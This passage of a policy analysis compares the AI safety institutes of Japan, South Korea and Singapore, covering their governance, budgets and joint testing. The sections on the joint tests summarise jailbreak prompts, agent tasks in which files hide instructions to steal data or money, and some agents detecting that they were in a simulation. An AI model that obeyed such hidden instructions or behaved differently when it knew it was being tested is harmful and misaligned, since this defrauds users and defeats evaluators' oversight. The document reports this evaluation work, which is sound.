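The outline doesn't define J-AISI's larger role, specify who supervises the institute, or give a date for the bill. It rejects regulating AI development and use as such, and keeps the national policy of promoting AI to make Japan more competitive. The government still intends to introduce penalties, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Nippon.com report from 27 November.

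Joint supervision would give J-AISI another source of money and a counterweight to METI. But it would not separate safety from promotion, because the Cabinet Office promotes AI too. The July plan gives the Cabinet Office the lead on industry-specific AI, attracting AI researchers and supporting innovative AI companies.

### South Korea's Article 12

South Korea's institute appears to be the only one of the three with its own article in a national law, Article 12 of the AI Basic Act. The institute opened in November 2024, about two months before the government promulgated the act. Article 12 is in a chapter on the sound development of AI and the foundations of trust. It follows articles on a presidential AI council and an AI policy centre (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

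The following chapter, on technology and industry, has 17 articles on topics such as training data, start-ups and data centres. Judging by the numbering, lawmakers added three of them after the original Act, including one on help with the cost of AI products and services. The list has no such additions in the chapters on trust and ethics.

The Act sets out companies' duties and penalties outside Article 12, in separate articles on transparency, safety, investigations and fines. This fits how Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, described its job on opening day. Asia Business Daily reported that he called it "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and promised to make sure Korean AI companies would face no obstacles when they went abroad.

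A consortium of 24 companies and institutions started work with the institute the same day. Kim said the members would share solutions so that safety regulations did not become obstacles. That could mean helping companies meet strict rules, which would improve safety, or arguing for weaker rules, which might not.

The institute has some permanence because it is written into law, and a minister can't repeal a law alone. But it isn't independent of ETRI or MSIT. Lee Jeong-heon's proposal to give the institute control of its own budget and hiring goes further than Japan's plan for a third supervisor, because the institute would make those decisions itself.

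South Korea's industry ministry and the Korea Development Bank handle most chip support, so the ministry that oversees the safety institute plays little part in loans to chipmakers.

MSIT has a stake in AI itself. If the institute found a serious fault in the leading entry to the national model competition, MSIT would have to choose between publicising the fault and protecting its own project.

### Singapore's agency and university

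IMDA, the government agency that both promotes and regulates the digital industry, is in charge of the Singapore AI Safety Institute, according to the institute. The Digital Trust Centre does the technical work.

The university setting gives researchers some distance from officials, because academics normally expect to publish and a ministry can't hold back a paper as easily as an internal report. But IMDA is one of the two funders of the centre's grant, which ends in September 2027. Researchers who need a renewal have a reason not to annoy the people who will decide on it.

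The institute's role also rests on a designation, which IMDA could presumably give to another body. A designation is quick to set up and easy to change, but it protects the institute less than a law would.

Other agencies, mainly EDB and A*STAR, handle chips. IMDA's potential conflict is again over AI models, because it helped launch a programme to build language models. If IMDA's institute tested those models, it would be examining IMDA's own project.

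### Does a promoting ministry weaken its safety institute?

A ministry that has promised a successful national AI project has good reason to avoid bad news about it. It can leave a post empty, delay a publication or direct the next grant towards company guidebooks, all without banning a test.

An organisation chart can show that a ministry has the means to act, but not that it has acted. It may not show whom staff actually report to, either. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department, but in November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) revealed that its staff were reporting to the White House. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

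As in the American case, evidence of interference is more likely to come from staff or journalists than from budget papers. It is unclear whether officials in Tokyo, Seoul or Singapore have dropped or softened any tests. The institutes' stated missions are easier to check, and all three missions combine safety with help for industry.

Japan's statement is the most explicit. In its April plan, the Cabinet Office calls J-AISI a public third-party body that examines AI from a neutral position. It then defines the institute's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI. The plan gives J-AISI three missions, in this order:

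- help good, trustworthy AI products and services to spread
- speed up innovation and make Japan's AI industry more competitive, partly through international standards
- prevent AI from harming people or property or threatening national security

The order may not reflect priority, but a body with this purpose would find it awkward to report that a promising Japanese product was too dangerous to use. J-AISI's working group on safety evaluation has a similar mix of aims. According to J-AISI, the group wants to help industries adopt AI smoothly and hopes this will ease problems in healthcare, employment and ageing. J-AISI's director may also have a private interest, having a second job at the insurer Sompo.

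Singapore says the Digital Trust Centre aims to help industry digitalise and to strengthen the country's position as a trusted hub. But it says the institute also studies whether people become emotionally dependent on AI or let it do too much of their thinking. Companies that want customers to use their products more have little to gain from such research.

In January 2026, METI wrote that J-AISI's safety and security functions were inadequate because its staffing and budget were weak. The Cabinet Office gave the same explanation for the institute's limited testing. METI's case for more staff and money suggests that it does not want a weak institute. But the ministry could still shape the institute's priorities, and many of the tools and guides in METI's plan would help companies bring AI to market.

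Britain offers another reason not to blame the choice of ministry alone, because a ministry that promotes industry can evidently support a strong safety body if it chooses to. The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also supports the technology industry. It is much larger than the Asian institutes, and its tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

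### What the institutes gain from their hosts

The best argument for staying close to industry is that it gives institutes access to unreleased models. Even the British institute can't force companies to share their models, so it relies on the goodwill of the leading developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider its access to be under threat.

J-AISI and Anthropic, an American AI developer, signed a cooperation agreement on 29 October 2025, the day Anthropic's chief executive visited Takaichi. They agreed to share information about evaluating models, develop tests and discuss trends in the technology. Takaichi thanked the company for its help with safety, government use of AI and start-ups, and said she hoped for more investment in Japan.

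A small testing body would struggle to arrange such a meeting alone. But when a government wants a company to invest, its institute may hesitate to embarrass that company. This conflict could arise soon, because the Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to test new products from companies that have signed agreements like this one.

The ruling party has proposed that companies around the world commission J-AISI to evaluate their most advanced models before release, which would tie the institute even more closely to developers. J-AISI would get early access to the models, but companies would choose their own evaluator, much as firms choose their auditors, and might give fewer commissions to one with a reputation for strictness.

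Voluntary access also fails when companies refuse it. According to the November outline, some companies did not cooperate with government investigations under the AI Act. Friendly relations with industry therefore can't fully replace a legal duty to provide information.

Shared experts are another benefit. J-AISI has partnership agreements with five bodies, including RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics, which do joint research with it and advise it. With about 30 people, it couldn't cover so many fields by itself. However, participants in the Cabinet Office's consultations this spring asked for a regular forum where the partners could speak frankly.

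IPA has a similar problem internally. In its May presentation, it warns that new duties can turn departments into silos, with staff, money and information spread among them and no clear priorities. J-AISI may be more at risk of neglect by a busy host than of deliberate pressure.

Close ties to ministries should also help guidance spread, because an institute outside government would have to persuade each ministry separately. METI and the communications ministry write Japan's AI guidelines for business, and J-AISI helps update them. The 12 ministries and agencies observe J-AISI's working group, which has subgroups for healthcare, robots, data quality and checks on whether products meet standards. The July plan calls for a system for using J-AISI's evaluation results in ministries' rules and operations. In Singapore, IMDA can use the Digital Trust Centre's findings in its own policy.

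The case for J-AISI's independence becomes stronger if its test results gain legal force. J-AISI can currently only advise, but under the planned revision of the AI Act, the government could order a provider to improve its safety measures and penalise it for disobeying. If J-AISI's tests became evidence for those orders, an unfavourable result could seriously harm a developer that METI supports, and J-AISI might come under pressure as a result. A right to publish results without METI's approval would protect it from some of that pressure. Another body could also test the models that METI has paid for.

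## Published work: what the three institutes have produced

The three institutes have mostly produced guidance, testing tools and tests of already released AI models. None is known to have published a test of a leading model before its release. Their most detailed research is in two joint tests with institutes from other countries. Singapore led one and half of the other.

### Guidance and standards

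J-AISI has concentrated on guidance. Its two main documents explain what to check when evaluating an AI system and how to carry out red teaming. J-AISI revised both in March 2025. It added sample checks for systems that handle images as well as text, along with detailed procedures from a red-teaming trial on a prototype. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, its other publications up to March 2026 include:

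- a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems
- a report on how AI can harm society
- a guidebook on data quality
- a framework for responding to AI incidents
- two guides for chief AI officers, the executives in charge of a company's use of AI

The guides for chief AI officers are mainly about management, including staffing, procurement and audits. They are meant to help companies earn more from AI as well as reduce its risks. Following them closely would not necessarily show a company whether its chatbot would help someone make a weapon.

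South Korea's best-known contribution is the first international standard on testing AI systems. ETRI, which hosts the Korean AISI, led its development. The standard covers tests of the training data, the finished model and any decline in performance after release. ETRI expects to finish a related standard on red teaming in December 2027.

The testing standard is weak evidence of what the Korean institute's budget buys. ETRI credits its standards researchers, who worked on it for five years before it came out in November 2025, so they started about four years before the safety institute opened. Research projects on medical devices funded their work.

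The Korean institute has been preparing a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of AI's abilities and risks. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said in May 2026 that the edition would add 26 South Korean cases on topics such as misuse, safeguards and false answers, according to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026).

Singapore's guidance includes the AI Verify framework. The Singapore institute's website also hosts *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide that Singapore and the other members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote together and finished in July. It covers how to set goals for an evaluation and choose suitable tests.

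### Tools and agreements with developers

Companies found it hard to apply J-AISI's guides because they first had to turn the advice into test questions and data. In September 2025 J-AISI released a free tool, along with its source code and datasets, that does some of this work. For example, the tool can automatically check whether a model gives out harmful information.

J-AISI hired NEC and other companies to build the tool, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. About ten AI companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements, and roughly 100 people attended its public meeting in February 2026. Industry has shown some interest, but it is unclear how many companies use the tool.

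J-AISI also gets test data from other bodies. The National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and J-AISI shares it with other countries under its own name. With help from contractors and partners, J-AISI publishes more than its staff could produce alone.

Singapore's main tool is Project Moonshot, software for testing language models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used it to run both joint tests, and the data from the language test is in Moonshot's public code repository. The institute says it has also translated local safety tests with Japan and worked with Canada to study whether AI models grade answers consistently across languages.

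Singapore also runs red-teaming challenges, which give testers from the region practice in attacking AI systems. J-AISI took part in January 2026 and invited private Japanese security companies to join, so the challenge also trained people outside the institutes. That training would not appear in a list of reports.

Japan has agreements with two leading American developers. Its October 2025 agreement with Anthropic covers the development of tests. The agreement with OpenAI, which the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) signed on 29 May 2026, is more tentative. J-AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes it as a way to explore cooperation on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity.

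Neither agreement's published summary promises access to unreleased models. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office still listed tests of frontier models as future work, and no test results from either agreement are known. The agreements could still be useful, because J-AISI would have to agree with a developer on methods and confidentiality before testing the developer's models.

### The joint test in ten languages

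All ten members of the network except the United States took part in its second joint test. They examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, and whether an AI model could grade the answers reliably. The network released the detailed results in June 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

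Singapore led the test and chose two open-weight models, which anyone can download: Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. The full set of questions and instructions contained 699 prompts:

- 251 attempts to get around the models' safeguards, known as jailbreaks
- 148 prompts about private or sensitive information
- 100 about violations of intellectual property, such as plagiarism
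- 100 about violent crime
- 100 about non-violent crime, such as money laundering

The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They used human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. Some languages had only part of the set. Canada's Cantonese version, for example, had 148 prompts and no jailbreaks.

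Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable (safe and relevant) and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes then judged the answers too, and their judgement counted when it differed from the model's.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report doesn't show which score belongs to which model. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. Results were weakest on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them.

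The two models weren't always safest in English. On privacy, their English results were about 8% and 14% below those in their best other language.

The AI judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 6.7% of the Korean ones. They usually disagreed when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about using a lock of a named man's hair for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and recommended legal advice. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it.

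This is a problem especially for small institutes, because grading answers with AI lets them run more tests with few staff. In Japanese, the AI judge would have graded almost one answer in five differently.

Vij and colleagues warn that they tested only two models, used results from a single run in each language, and had few graders for most languages. Translation also changed what some prompts tested. For example, one prompt about copyright used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, and the Canadian graders pointed out that his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to the models people use now, though the lessons about translation and grading are likely to last longer.

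### The joint test of AI agents

The same nine members took part in the third joint test, on AI agents, and released the results in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the network's largest test so far. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

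For fraud and leaks, the testers gave agents 156 tasks and a choice of simulated tools, such as programs for reading files or sending money. They did this in English and eight other languages: the earlier list without Cantonese and Malay, but with Hindi. There were three kinds of task:

| Tasks | Situation | Example of safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport | Refuse |
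| 38 | The request is harmless, but a file or website contains a hidden instruction to steal data or money | Ignore the hidden instruction |
| 25 | The request is harmless but easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one contains a password | Leave out the password |

Each institute's graders read the agent's reasoning, tool use and final answer, then marked the task as a pass or a fail. Two AI judges graded the same records. The larger agent, a closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller one, an open-weight model, passed 23%. Their best results in any language were about 57% and 35%, respectively.

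These scores are much lower than those in the earlier language test, but the two tests used different models and tasks. An agent could also fail without doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or misusing a tool, and about 30% of the harmless English tasks failed for technical reasons.

A higher pass rate on this test could come from better safeguards or from weaker abilities. The Canadian team found that agents sometimes seemed safer in Farsi because they couldn't carry out the harmful instructions, and it expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

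In South Korea's results, the bigger agent passed 59.5% of tasks in English but 39.5% in Korean. Fifty results changed from a pass in English to a fail in Korean, and nine changed the other way. The Korean team noticed that agents were more likely in Korean than in English to go straight ahead with a task without asking the user to clarify or confirm.

The gap was smaller in Japanese. On tasks with a malicious user, the better agent passed 49% in English and 44% in Japanese. On harmless but risky requests, it passed 68% in English and 72% in Japanese.

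The Korean institute also ran its own experiments, in which it varied one agent's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and ran the test five times at each of 11 settings. Temperature made no significant difference to safety. The institute then tested six other models. Larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, but one large model did worse on fraud. The team couldn't tell whether this was a real weakness or a mistake by the AI judge.

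The AI judges were less reliable here than in the language test. Depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually too lenient, but on Japanese tasks with hidden instructions, an AI judge passed the better agent on only 29%, while Japan's graders passed it on 58%.

Seah and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences. They report one run for each combination of language and model, and a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks. Some translations broke the tools or made them inconsistent with the tasks. A few agents also detected that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently with real accounts and money.

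### The cybersecurity tests

Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also reports. None of the three Asian institutes ran them, but South Korea helped analyse the results with Canada and Kenya. Seah and colleagues don't name Japan or Singapore in either role.

The tests used two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking a code. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. In one set of runs, the better of two open models solved 67.5% of Intercode but 10.5% of Cybench.

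Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of 1,190 attempts per model. An attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. One round of testing could use almost 3 billion tokens per model, though many attempts ended early. The testers then repeated the tests with different temperatures, instructions and tools.

They also found ways to save computing power. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and running more than five attempts per task made the results little more certain. But a more capable model might make better use of extra tokens, so testing with a low limit could miss a dangerous ability.

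Checking the results also took skilled work. In one task, the instructions gave a file the wrong name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The testers found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Without such checks, an institute could judge a model safe when it had failed only because the test was broken.

The testers evaluated only two models, and the results remained quite uncertain even with ten attempts per task. The models' scores are therefore less useful than what the testers learned about running this kind of evaluation.

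### What each kind of work requires

The table sorts the institutes' known work by type. An institute could test a model privately, so "none known" doesn't prove that no test took place.

| Work | Japan | Singapore | South Korea | Main needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Guides to evaluation, red teaming, data quality and incidents | AI Verify framework and a share in the network's guide | Korean edition of the international report, in preparation in May 2026 | Expert staff |
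| Tools | Open-source testing tool, built by contractors | Project Moonshot, with IMDA and its foundation | Shared test facility, requested | Engineers or money for contractors |
| Tests of released models | Part in both joint tests | Led the language test and half of the agent test | Part in both joint tests, with extra experiments | Graders, engineers and computing power |
| Tests before release | Planned | None known | None known | Access to models, as well as staff and computing power |

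Guidance is the easiest to produce on a small budget because it needs expert writers but little computing power. That helps explain how J-AISI published so many guides with only 380 million yen ($2.4 million) in project funding.

Testing released models takes more people, even when the models are free to download. Judging by the order of names in the agent report, about twelve contributors came from Singapore, seven from South Korea and three from Japan, including J-AISI's director. A test like this could occupy all seven members of the Korean evaluation team.

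More computing power would help most with tests of agents, where the Korean institute's five GPU servers would limit how many models and settings it could compare. It would do little for the Japanese language test, where the harder problem was finding enough people to check the grades.

To test a model before release, an institute also needs the developer's cooperation. METR (2026), an independent American testing organisation, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic gave METR access to the model and its visible reasoning for ten working days. The company also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee.

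Even with this access, METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic and ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An institute that has to hire a contractor for each new test would struggle to do much in ten days. It would need staff and working tools ready before it received the model.

Matching the staff and budget of Britain's institute wouldn't by itself let J-AISI test models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) covered reports that Britain's institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

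### Why a count of publications doesn't measure risk reduced

Counting publications would favour work that takes less effort. Each of J-AISI's guides for chief AI officers would count as much as the whole agent test, for which the institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. A count could also easily include the same work several times, because all nine institutes can list the agent test as their own and a revised guide can look like a new one.

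A publication reduces risk only if someone acts on it. A developer has to fix a fault, or a company has to test its product and change or withdraw it if the result is bad. The joint reports are harder for buyers to act on because they hide which results belong to which model. A hospital choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 couldn't use the language test to pick the safer one.

Developers can still learn from the types of failure in the reports, such as answers that give a warning and then help anyway. But they might have found and fixed the same problems without the institutes. To estimate how much risk a test removed, a reader would need to know what the developer changed because of it and whether the model then passed a repeat test.

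Some of an institute's most useful work may never be published. If testers find a way to make an unreleased model help with a cyberattack, they should tell the developer before the public, so an institute that did this well could publish very little. The number of serious faults it found, and how many of them developers fixed, would be better evidence of its value than its publications, but no such figures are known for Japan, South Korea or Singapore.

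## Official and outside assessments: are the institutes too small?

The Japanese government considers its own institute too small. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI had far less money and far fewer people than its British and American counterparts, and that as a result it had produced only guides for companies. The comparison holds for Britain but only partly for the United States, and J-AISI has problems that a larger budget wouldn't solve.

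### Japan's judgement of its own institute

The Cabinet Office found three main gaps in J-AISI's work:

- J-AISI lacked the staff and equipment to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself.
- It had not become a coordinator for the national research institutes, which already know a good deal about AI safety, and mostly just used their results.
- It did not check AI models for deliberate malfunctions, attempts to steer people's opinions, or backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave).

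The Cabinet Office compared J-AISI's 31 people with more than 200 at Britain's institute, which had about 90 specialists and a target of 300. Using information from 2024, it put the American institute's staff at about 30, about the same as J-AISI's, but J-AISI itself put the American staff at about 60.

The funding comparison was also out of date. The Cabinet Office compared J-AISI's 380 million yen ($2.4 million) with $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Later in the same document, it described the 8.8 billion yen ($56 million) that J-AISI and the research institute AIST had just received, more than five times the American figure. J-AISI was short of money in its first two years, but by April its more pressing problem was turning a large temporary grant into working tests.

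Besides producing guides, J-AISI took part in both joint tests with other institutes and repeated the Japanese language test on its own systems. But it lacked the capacity to design and run such tests alone.

In its March report, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) added causes other than money, including civil service pay limits. It also called itself a "virtual organization" whose many member bodies have different rules for handling information, and wrote that its layers of governance made quick decisions difficult.

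These assessments come from people with an interest in a bigger institute. J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, spoke to the ruling party's digital policy group about strengthening J-AISI on 26 November 2025, three weeks before the group published its proposals. The criticism is still fairly credible, because the Cabinet Office named specific tests that J-AISI wasn't doing and admitted a weakness in an institute that the government had made central to its policy.

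### What happened to the ruling party's proposals

In December 2025, the ruling party's digital policy group asked the government to treat Britain's institute as the benchmark and made five proposals. The government has acted on most of them, but none is known to be complete.

| Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|
| Use the new budget to reach 60 staff quickly | Money provided; still about 30 staff in March 2026, with no later count known |
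| Secondees from every ministry, and several from those that handle digital policy | The Cabinet Office was seeking 13 in April; the number who arrived is unknown |
| Higher and more flexible pay than the civil service offers | Change to IPA's pay system planned; no result known |
| Cabinet Office as joint supervisor, with stable grants from it and METI | Not in place on 1 July; joint supervision needs a change in the law |
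| An international AI summit in Japan soon | The party now wants Japan to bid for the fiscal 2028 summit |

Five months later, the Liberal Democratic Party repeated its demands on staff, secondees, pay and funding in its AI policy white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026). It presumably still considered them unmet. In July, the government again promised, in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2026), to expand J-AISI's staff and prepare its evaluation environment.

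J-AISI has made more progress on agreements with AI developers, which the party also wanted, and has since signed a second one. The least progress has been on regular funding and the legal change, which J-AISI can't make itself.

### Assessments of South Korea and Singapore

In South Korea, the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon has made similar criticisms of the country's institute, saying it lacks computing power and depends too much on its host. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, would rather leave much of the testing to specialist companies. Provided those companies exist, this would require a smaller institute than doing everything in-house.

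Japan's Cabinet Office groups South Korea and Singapore with Canada, as countries that rely on open-source software and researchers outside their institutes to produce guidance that companies can use. Britain and the United States instead build their own testing capacity, while the European Union relies more on law. The Cabinet Office wants Japan to combine all three approaches.

By that account, a small staff in Seoul or Singapore could be deliberate. This explanation fits Singapore fairly well, since the state shares its testing software and introduces companies to private testers. It fits South Korea less well, because the government is also funding models that it hopes will rank among the world's best, and those models will need testing.

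Singapore's institute is the hardest to judge, because without a published headcount or separate budget an outsider can't compare its resources with its work.

### Arguments for larger budgets

The main argument for giving the institutes more money is that risks grow as governments promote AI. In Japanese surveys that the Cabinet Office presented in March 2026, the share of individuals who used generative AI rose from 9% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, while the share of companies using it at work rose from 47% to 55%. The government has since given 180,000 employees access to its own AI system.

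The models have also become more dangerous. The party's white paper cites Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from general release in April 2026 because it could find large numbers of unknown software vulnerabilities by itself. A guide for companies is little help against an attacker with such a model. The government would need people who can measure what the model can do and warn banks or power grid operators.

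However, risk doesn't rise in proportion to subsidies. If Japan doubled its support for Rapidus, the gap between chip and safety spending would grow, but the number of chatbots to test would not. Much of the danger also comes from foreign models that would reach Japan without any subsidy. An institute's budget should therefore depend on the number and abilities of the AI systems in use. By that measure, the 387.3 billion yen ($2.5 billion) for robot AI is a better reason for more testing than a much larger sum for a factory, because it is meant to produce models that will control machines near people.

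Japan's light regulation gives its institute more to do. *Post Election Japan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the country's approach as adoption first, with guidance and safety evaluation instead of broad approval rules. If the state doesn't require proof of safety before a product goes on sale, it depends more on finding faults afterwards. Hogan Lovells expects customers to ask more often for risk assessments and evidence of security, so companies could pay for some of this testing themselves. But a company that buys a chatbot wants to know whether it leaks customer data, and has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

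Testing also needs scarce experts and a lot of computing power. A larger budget can buy computing power fairly quickly, but it may not produce more experts. If an institute can't pay market salaries, the extra money goes to contractors, who recruit from the same small group of people. South Korea's science ministry had this problem when staffing its new AI unit.

An institute's legal form can matter as much as its budget. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) links pay and flexibility to the case for making Germany's planned institute a GmbH, a type of limited company. Japan's plan to change IPA's pay system is a smaller step in the same direction. Permanent funding would probably help too.

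### Arguments against relying on the ratio

A high ratio of chip spending to safety spending is partly unavoidable, because a chip factory needs expensive buildings and machines, while a safety evaluation mainly needs people and some servers.

But the low cost of testing is also a reason to fund it. A staff of 100 would cost about 2 billion yen a year, less than 0.2% of METI's initial chip and AI budget for fiscal 2026. Japan could pay for this without noticeably reducing its support for industry. If J-AISI still has too few people, pay rules, temporary funding or a lack of priority are more likely causes than the cost of chip factories.

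Other public bodies also do safety work, which is another reason for caution. Japan's communications research institute, NICT, is launching an international contest with MITRE, an American non-profit, to find weaknesses in AI agents. The first round is in Virginia on 16–17 December and targets an agent that handles email, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *NICTと米MITRE、AIエージェントの弱点探す競技会を12月に米国で 初回はメール代行AI* (2026). Japan's education ministry funds research on reliable AI, and South Korea's science ministry spends more on safety outside its institute than inside it.

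These bodies should count towards a country's total, but they don't necessarily fill the gaps in an institute's work. A contest can uncover a new kind of attack, but no one is then required to test every new model against it. The Cabinet Office complained that Japan had the expertise but J-AISI wasn't directing it. People it consulted this spring wanted J-AISI to strengthen the whole system without making every research body do the same work. To do that, J-AISI needs staff who understand the research well enough to find what is missing.

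Small countries can also share tests. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8–9 October, with 30 participants (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). The Korean side presented its work on testing models that handle several kinds of input, such as images and text, by attacking them. Japan will need such methods for its robots. Britain and Canada have gone further by setting up a fund worth about 3 billion yen ($19 million) for research on keeping AI in line with human values.

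Published results can save even more work. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Officials in Tokyo or Singapore can use these figures to estimate how soon a dangerous ability will become freely available, without paying for their own tests.

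But a country that borrows tests depends on other governments to keep publishing them. The American institute has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Britain's institute is steadier, but *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Some tests also have to be local. In the joint test of AI agents, the better agent did so much worse in Korean than in English that an English result would have been a poor guide for South Korea.

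The last argument is that few leading models come from these countries. According to the Cabinet Office's March figures, private AI investment in 2024 was $0.93 billion in Japan, $1.33 billion in South Korea and $109 billion in the United States. An American institute is closer to the companies that build leading models and can more easily test those models before release.

This is a good reason for the Asian institutes not to copy every American test, but they still have reason to test foreign models, because people use them everywhere. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in November that Japan's planned revision of its AI Act would cover foreign providers of models that someone could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism. Officials enforcing the revised law would need to know what those models can do.

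Japan also intends to build stronger models of its own. The party wants METI's robot AI project to match the world's top models as a base for agents by 2027. That target may be too ambitious, but a government that funds the attempt should also plan to test the result. In the meantime, many Japanese products will be built on foreign models, and a fault in one model could affect every product that uses it.

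### A budget based on tasks

A better way to set J-AISI's budget is to decide which tests it should run and work out their cost. The government has already set most of the tasks. Under the April roadmap, J-AISI's 60 staff in fiscal 2026 mainly prepare for testing. In fiscal 2028, its 100 staff should be running the tests, supporting a certification scheme and proposing international standards. The tests also cover deepfakes and copyright infringement.

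The roadmap doesn't assign people to tasks. One possible division would be:

| Task | With 60 staff | With 100 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Guides, standards and certification | 16 | 20 |
| Building benchmarks and tools | 14 | 18 |
| Running model evaluations | 8 | 32 |
| Security, incidents and help with investigations | 9 | 14 |
| International work and administration | 13 | 16 |

Most of the growth from 60 to 100 staff goes to running evaluations, because that is the main thing J-AISI couldn't do in April. If a team of eight needs six weeks to prepare for a model, test it and check the results, it can cover about eight models a year. Four teams could cover 32, but new versions of the leading models come out every few months, and J-AISI is also supposed to test agents and robots.

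The joint cybersecurity test gives a rough idea of the computing cost. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, one round of almost 3 billion tokens would cost about $15,000. If a full evaluation took twenty such rounds to cover several dangers and languages, it would cost about $300,000, or 47 million yen, per model.

J-AISI would also need its own servers for open-weight models. At the price South Korea planned to pay in 2026, ten servers with eight processors each would cost about 1.2 billion yen ($7.6 million), or 300 million yen a year over four years. The Cabinet Office's project outline lists eight categories of benchmarks, including security, agents, robotics and attempts to get around safeguards. The estimate below allows 100 million yen a year for each category and doubles this by fiscal 2028, as J-AISI adds industries.

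| Yearly cost, billion yen | 60 staff | 100 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, at 20 million yen each | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Use of developers' models | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Servers (10, then 20) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Benchmarks and outside experts | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Total | 2.7 | 5.7 |

The totals convert to about $17 million and $37 million, and could easily be wrong by half. The larger budget would rise to 8.7 billion yen ($56 million) if evaluations needed three times as many tokens, and fall to 4.2 billion yen ($27 million) if developers gave J-AISI free access for testing.

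J-AISI and AIST together have about 7 billion yen ($45 million) a year. If J-AISI receives half, it can pay for the 60-person plan but not the 100-person one. Its present budget therefore isn't obviously too small for the first stage, but the funding is unsuitable because it is temporary and mostly pays for contractors' projects.

The ratio of chip and AI budgets to institute funding would be a poor target, because J-AISI could become much better at testing while the ratio got worse. METI's latest pair of budgets for chips and AI is about 170 times the temporary grant that J-AISI and AIST share, but it would be about 260 times the estimated regular budget of a 100-person institute.

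The 13 secondees would fill few of the evaluation posts, because the Cabinet Office wanted none of them specifically to run model tests. J-AISI would have to hire nearly all 32 evaluators directly, which depends on the change to IPA's pay system. If it can't hire them, it should probably cut tasks before it asks for more money. In this spring's consultations, people advised the government to set priorities that match J-AISI's resources and schedule. The party's white paper has since added more work, such as helping the education ministry with guidelines for companies that supply AI to schools.

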